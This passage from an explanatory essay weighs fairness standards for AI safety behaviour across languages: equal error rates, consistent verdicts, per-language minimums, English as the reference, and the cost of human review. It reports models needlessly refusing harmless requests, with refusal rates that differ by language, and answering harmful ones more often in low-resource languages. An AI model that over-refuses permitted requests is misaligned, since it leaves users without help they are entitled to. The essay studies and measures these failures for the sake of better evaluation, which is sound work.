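Suppose that $H$ is 0.9 and $O$ is 0.1 in both languages, and that 10% of English requests and 2% of Swahili requests are harmful. The model refuses 18% of English requests and 11.6% of Swahili ones. The refusal rates differ by 6.4 points even though the model treats the same kind of request the same way in both languages.

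### Equal rates of both errors

A better standard requires the model to make each error, refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one, equally often in both languages. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call this *equalized odds*. A model cannot meet it by refusing more harmless requests in the second language, because that widens the gap in over-refusal.

A garbled reply to a harmless question doesn't count as a refusal, so a model that writes nonsense can have a very low over-refusal rate, as Llama did in Dahir's Somali test. The standard would avoid this problem by counting useful answers to harmless requests instead of refusals.

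Equal error rates can also hide differences in how much the errors matter. A model might refuse five harmless requests in each of two languages, but the refused requests might be about frozen computers in English and about contraception in the other language. A needless refusal hurts the person who asked, while a harmful answer usually hurts someone else. A fraudulent text message in Swahili mostly threatens Swahili speakers, including those who have never used a chatbot, but malware can threaten speakers of any language.

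### The same verdict on every request

The strictest standard asks for the same verdict on each pair of parallel requests. It applies an old principle, that like cases deserve like treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave this principle a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). They had decisions about people in mind, and required that the outcomes of two people differ no more than the people themselves differ, on some agreed measure. For a request $x$ that the model refuses with probability $p$ and its translation $y$ that it refuses with probability $q$, the condition is

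$$|p-q| \le d(x,y),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two requests, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If the English and Swahili versions are really the same request, $d$ is 0 and the refusal probabilities must match. If *kuua* ("kill") sounds more violent to a Swahili speaker than "kill" does to an English-speaking programmer, reviewers might set $d$ at 0.1, and refusal probabilities of 10% and 20% would pass.

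The condition doesn't specify how to choose $d$. Dwork and colleagues assume that a suitable measure exists, and in a multilingual test, whoever decides that a translation is faithful makes that choice. A model that refuses every request also meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with the goal of keeping the decision-maker's losses low.

Verdicts can agree perfectly across languages and still be wrong. In the example, the model could reach perfect agreement by copying its English verdicts into the second language, including the five harmful requests it answers and the five harmless ones it refuses. Speakers of the second language would gain overall, since their wrong verdicts would fall from 30 to 10. But if the model had been correctly answering four of those five harmless requests in their language, they would lose those answers only because the model gets them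 wrong in English. Copying would produce perfect agreement even if the English verdicts were no better than chance.

Agreement between languages is also the wrong goal when the right verdict differs between them. Suppose that 8 of the 100 requests are harmless in English but harmful in the second language, because a word in them is a slur there. A model that made no mistakes would flip on exactly those 8, so a model that never flipped would get each of them wrong in one language. The ideal flip rate is therefore the share of requests whose right verdict differs, which is zero only if the requests are truly parallel.

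### Equal helpfulness after safety training

Under a fourth standard, safety training would reduce helpfulness equally for all speakers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* shows that the reduction is often unequal.

An equal loss can still harm some speakers more than others. Suppose safety training lowers a helpfulness score from 90 to 80 in English and from 30 to 20 in Somali. Both scores fall by 10 points, but Somali speakers lose a third of the help they had. If the model had already been useless in Somali, their measured loss would have been zero because there was no help to lose.

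The loss of helpfulness also needs to be weighed against the protection gained. Qwen3-8B lost helpfulness mainly in English, but English speakers probably also got most of the protection. The Gemma-3 result is harder to defend because speakers of other languages lost more helpfulness than English speakers did, for about the same protection.

### A minimum in every language

A minimum standard applies to each language separately. For example, a regulator could require a model to refuse at least 80% of harmful requests and at most 15% of harmless ones in every language it serves. The model in the example would meet this standard in English, where it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, but would miss both limits in the second language, where it refuses 60% and 20%. Making its English performance as bad as its performance in the second language would equalize the errors,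 but the model would fail the standard in both.

A minimum standard can detect failures that a comparison between languages misses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters and general models on harmful and harmless texts in seven South-East Asian languages, each paired with an English version. Its main score, which has a maximum of 100, is higher when a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. For requests on general topics, GPT-4o scored 94.9 in English and 92.3 on average in the other languages. For requests to write content that breaks local norms, it scored 65.2 and 59.7. The gap between languages was only 2.6 points for general topics and 5.5 for local norms, but the score was about 30 points lower for local norms in both versions. Some of that drop may come from the score itself, which tends to be lower when fewer of the texts are harmful. Still,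 a similarly low score in English does not make the model more reliable for a Thai speaker asking about Thailand.

A minimum still permits large differences between languages above it. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests in English and 81% in Yoruba would pass. Developers would also press for a low threshold. And a minimum "in every language" requires someone to decide what counts as a language. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of 27 safety benchmarks do not account for dialects or for sentences that mix languages, though many people write this way. Indonesian researchers found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave far more unsafe replies in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese. The filters that block unusual text stopped 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages, an even higher share than in Bengali.

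Checking a minimum also takes a larger test than people tend to expect. A model that refuses 45 of 50 harmful requests has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%, so even the English result in the example isn't enough to show that the model meets the 80% minimum. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and the same rates, the intervals would be 85% to 93% for harmful requests and 7% to 15% for harmless ones, which just meets both thresholds.

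Of these standards, a minimum standard for both errors is the easiest to enforce and the hardest to cheat. Equal rates of both errors across languages is a better long-term aim, because a system can meet the minimum and still do worse in some languages than in others. The flip rate is most useful for finding requests to review, since a flip means that at least one verdict is wrong or that the two requests aren't equivalent.

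### Should English be the reference?

There are good practical reasons to compare every language with English. Most models make fewer mistakes in English, which also has the most tests and available reviewers. Using one reference language also keeps the work manageable. For the 24 official languages of the European Union, comparing each with English takes 23 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 276. English is also the relevant comparison for the usual complaint that speakers of other languages get worse service than English speakers.

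Treating the English verdict as correct would turn English mistakes, such as the Grok models' harmful answers, into the standard. It would also give more weight to the harms that English speakers worry about. Mustafa and Wu give the example of FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with deliberately difficult prompts that draw on Chinese values. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 53% of its prompts, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two simpler Chinese sets. Their difficulty probably explains part of the difference, but a model could match its English verdicts on every translated request and still do badly on tests like FLAMES.

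The judgment of competent reviewers who speak each language is a better standard for the model's verdicts in that language than a majority vote across languages. A majority vote would avoid giving English a special role, but it would treat a mistake as correct whenever the model makes it in most languages, and ten European languages could outvote Thai on a question about Thailand. English can still serve as a comparison group, with reviewers checking its verdicts in the same way.

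Equal treatment also raises the question of who chooses the reviewers and writes their instructions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's framework (what counts as harm, which scores to use) from authority over its content (tasks, data and languages). In a 2025 joint government exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Swahili. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues found that, among twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence.

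If outsiders define harm and Swahili speakers only translate, the test still depends on an outside standard. Letting local institutions define harm for their own languages also has a drawback, because a government institute might count criticism of the government as harm.

### When different verdicts on the same words are right

Three kinds of reason could justify different verdicts on what looks like the same request. The law may differ, as with the Eliot poem that was out of copyright in Canada. The danger may differ, since a map of where a minority lives is ordinary geography in most countries but could help a mob in a country with ethnic violence. Or the words may mean something different, in which case the requests aren't the same.

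The argument for allowing such differences is that one global rule would fit many places badly. Mustafa and Wu cite research showing that people in different countries rate the severity of the same harms differently, although they don't conclude that harm itself is relative to culture. The risk is that developers can use "local context" to excuse almost anything. For example, a developer that never tested its model in Amharic could describe the resulting verdicts as culturally adapted.

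Local people also disagree about what the local standard is. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each text in their test of local norms, and the annotators disagreed more on these texts than on general topics. Some thought that criticizing Thailand's royal family was safe, and others thought it was unsafe. Insulting the family has legal consequences, but criticizing it is not illegal. Texts without a clear majority got a third label, "sensitive". The main tests counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful, so a filter was expected to let the question through but be strict about the reply. This is sensible for many borderline requests. SafetyBench, the Chinese and English benchmark, takes the cruder approach of leaving out all sensitive topics, because the Chinese and English answers to political questions diverged too much.

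Several checks could help distinguish a justified difference from neglect. The most useful is to state the user's location in the request and vary it separately from the language, as the Korean test ROK-FORTRESS does with its settings. Laws apply to places, and someone can write Thai in London or English in Bangkok. Local law or danger may explain a verdict that changes with the location, but the law can't explain one that changes with the language while the location stays the same. This matters most for people who have left a country, since a model that applied Iranian restrictions to every request in Persian would impose them on Iranians in Los Angeles.

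A second check is to use requests that have nothing local about them, such as the question about a frozen computer. No law or custom explains why a model would refuse that question in only one language. A third check is whether the developer can show a rule that it wrote before anyone complained, and whether local reviewers agree with that rule. Rerunning prompts gives weaker evidence. A deliberate rule should produce steady verdicts, while Zhang and colleagues found the most mixed verdicts on identical prompts in low-resource languages. But a badly trained model can also be consistently wrong.

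Even a real legal difference between countries may not settle whether answers should differ. A company that ignores a country's laws may lose the right to operate there, which would leave speakers there without the service. A company that obeys every law may refuse to discuss corruption or religion where people most need the information. Telling users when the law has affected an answer lets them look elsewhere, though it doesn't resolve this conflict.

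### Making the better-served language worse

The last row of the invented table equalizes both error rates across the two languages by making English worse. English speakers get 20 more wrong verdicts, and speakers of the second language gain nothing. If equality matters for its own sake, this change is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

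The objection is strong against degrading a service, but some changes only look like levelling down. When a model answers too many harmful requests in English, as the Grok models did, making it refuse more of them corrects an error, even if English users experience it as a loss. A developer might also move some of its reviewers from English to Yoruba. If that adds one wrong verdict in English and removes ten in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers benefit.

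There is also a case for holding back a capability in every language until the safeguards work in all of them. People can switch languages, so for the most dangerous kinds of request, weak protection in one language puts everyone at risk, not only its speakers. English speakers would lose some help for a while, but possible victims in any country would benefit. This argument doesn't work for ordinary borderline requests, where withholding a good English answer protects nobody.

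A requirement of equality might also backfire, because the easiest way to comply could be to block the languages with the worst results. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange wrote in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) that they knew of no documented case in which a developer had cut off a capability entirely in particular languages, though developers had restricted some features, such as image generation and singing, for everyone. Developers could meet a minimum standard the same way if it covered only the languages they choose to offer.

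### What company documents and laws say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override to "guidelines" that a model can set aside when the context suggests it. Its main principles include a commitment that localization will never override anything above the level of a guideline in OpenAI's own consumer products, except to comply with the law. Root rules include most prohibitions on serious harm, so a model that refuses a seriously harmful request in English but answers it in Yoruba is breaking OpenAI's rules, and localization does not justify the difference. OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in those products, with no condition about language.

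A later statement, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), is more specific. It covers work with governments on local versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI allows localization to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires it to leave something out, each affected reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Users should therefore be able to tell a legal restriction from an ordinary refusal, which would help distinguish justified differences from neglect.

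These commitments concern changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, so they leave out most of the differences that researchers have measured. Probably no one at OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2 should refuse sentences in English that it completes in Swahili, so OpenAI would not notify users of that difference. Neither the main principles nor the localization statement sets a target for refusals or errors by language. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It encourages but does not require other companies that build on its models to adopt the localization commitment, so someone using a Kenyan firm's app may not benefit from it.

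OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* include guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". None of the listed changes mentions language, though a warning that a model's Somali is poor would fit well in the new section.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects speakers more generally. Article 21 prohibits discrimination based on language, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. Kanepajs and colleagues argue that failing to make language models meet basic safety standards in every language could violate Article 21. They add that the preamble to the EU AI Act calls for AI to be developed in line with the Charter.

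This argument is weaker against a private developer, because the Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't itself create duties. The argument would be more promising against a public office whose chatbot refused harmless questions in one official language. Kanepajs and colleagues recommend that the EU's AI Office make developers report on capabilities and weaknesses by language. That recommendation would be unnecessary if Article 21 already required developers to measure them.

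Outside Europe, few governments ask anything of developers on this point. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed government policy in 135 countries up to September 2025. Of these, 47 had frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity, and 52 had related government projects, such as local-language technology. Few of the frameworks required developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions. Across all the topics in the index, 78% of frameworks in developing countries were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones, so speakers of many low-resource languages live under non-binding frameworks.

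Adams and colleagues argue that countries should agree on minimum rights protections before making their AI rules compatible with one another. Their summary list of areas that need binding minimums includes children's rights, misinformation and transparency, but not language. A minimum standard for safety verdicts in each language would fit their argument.

### What developers would have to do

To meet any of these standards, a developer would need people who speak each language to review requests and replies, and tests that measure both errors. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 7 don't measure over-refusal. The obvious objection is cost, since the world has more than 7,000 languages and a company can't hire reviewers and write tests for all of them.

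Running the tests is cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages to five leading 2024 models. They estimated that all the model calls cost $134.54, or about $1.12 per model and language. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered harmful requests more often in languages with less text online, while none of the five refused harmless requests significantly more often in those languages. The models are now old, but the price suggests that computing costs do not justify leaving a language untested.

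Human review costs more than relying on machine translation and automatic labels, but skipping it produces errors. Kanepajs and colleagues used both automated methods. When they checked the 19 harmful Latvian prompts that the models had answered, they found that translation had made two of them harmless. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every reply to 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the work would take roughly 67 hours per language. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid translators who adapt texts for local readers between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, review would cost about $1,300 to $3,600 per language, or $130,000 to $360,000 for 100 languages. By comparison, Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at more than $100 million in 2024.

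This estimate leaves out writing good requests, repeating runs and doing new reviews for each model. It also assumes that trained reviewers exist, and money can't quickly fix a shortage of them. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. AraSafe collected 12,000 Arabic prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

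Still, the objection has good replies. Developers can share tests, so each language needs only one test set, updated regularly. Small amounts of good data can also help a lot. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. In a contest to detect hate speech in four languages, the best system did slightly better in Bodo, the language with the fewest resources, than in English (an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.81). The organizers attribute this partly to more consistent human labels, although the Bodo examples were also easier.

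Developers could also start with some languages and add others later. Kanepajs and colleagues propose that developers first report how well their models work in the 24 official EU languages, but test resistance to attacks in all natural languages. This split makes sense because a harmful answer in any language can hurt people elsewhere, while poor help mainly affects those who speak the language. The drawback is that speakers of the smallest languages would always be the last to get good help. Many people would have to wait, since low-resource languages make up over 90% of the world's languages and have about 1.2 billion speakers.

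Publishing safety results for each language takes less work than improving them. Kanepajs and colleagues think it would be premature to require a particular score, because there is no agreed test, but they expect disclosure to help users choose and to push developers to compete. They point out that the EU required emissions reporting before it set stricter limits. A table of weak languages could help attackers, but attackers can already find those languages by trying them, and developers can publish a rate without publishing the prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues released their code and results but withheld the translated material. A developer that found a serious weakness could reasonably fix it before publishing the result.

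The published figures need to cover both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, since a developer could lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more. Reports should also state the share of off-target replies, the size of the test and who judged the replies.

Publishing a list of supported languages would take even less work. To be useful, the list should distinguish languages in which the developer has tested for both errors, those in which it has tested only general ability, and those it hasn't tested at all. Developers might use such a list as a disclaimer and shorten it to avoid responsibility. That would matter less if the chatbot warned users, in their own language, when the developer hadn't tested its safety in that language.

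### Routing requests through English

For languages with no reviewers and little data, a service could translate each request into English, have the model judge and answer it in English, and translate the answer back. This would extend the model's English safety training to any language a translation program can handle, but it would require some extra computing.

Translation errors are the main problem with routing requests through English. *Digital Trends*, drawing on a report by the news site Rest of World, describes machine translations into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A user could get a fluent but dangerous reply even if the English verdict and answer were both correct. Translation can also change whether a request sounds harmful, as it did with the Bengali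 version of "hot-wire a car". Routing also can't do better than the English verdicts, because it copies their errors. Kanepajs and colleagues cite evidence that a related method, telling a model to "think in English", may improve safety but make the model less effective in language-specific contexts.

Routing could be more useful as a second opinion. The service would get one verdict directly and another through English, then send disagreements to a reviewer. Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource in these languages, and this would direct it to requests where at least one verdict is probably wrong. This method would miss any mistake that the model makes both ways, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of requests on which the verdicts agree.
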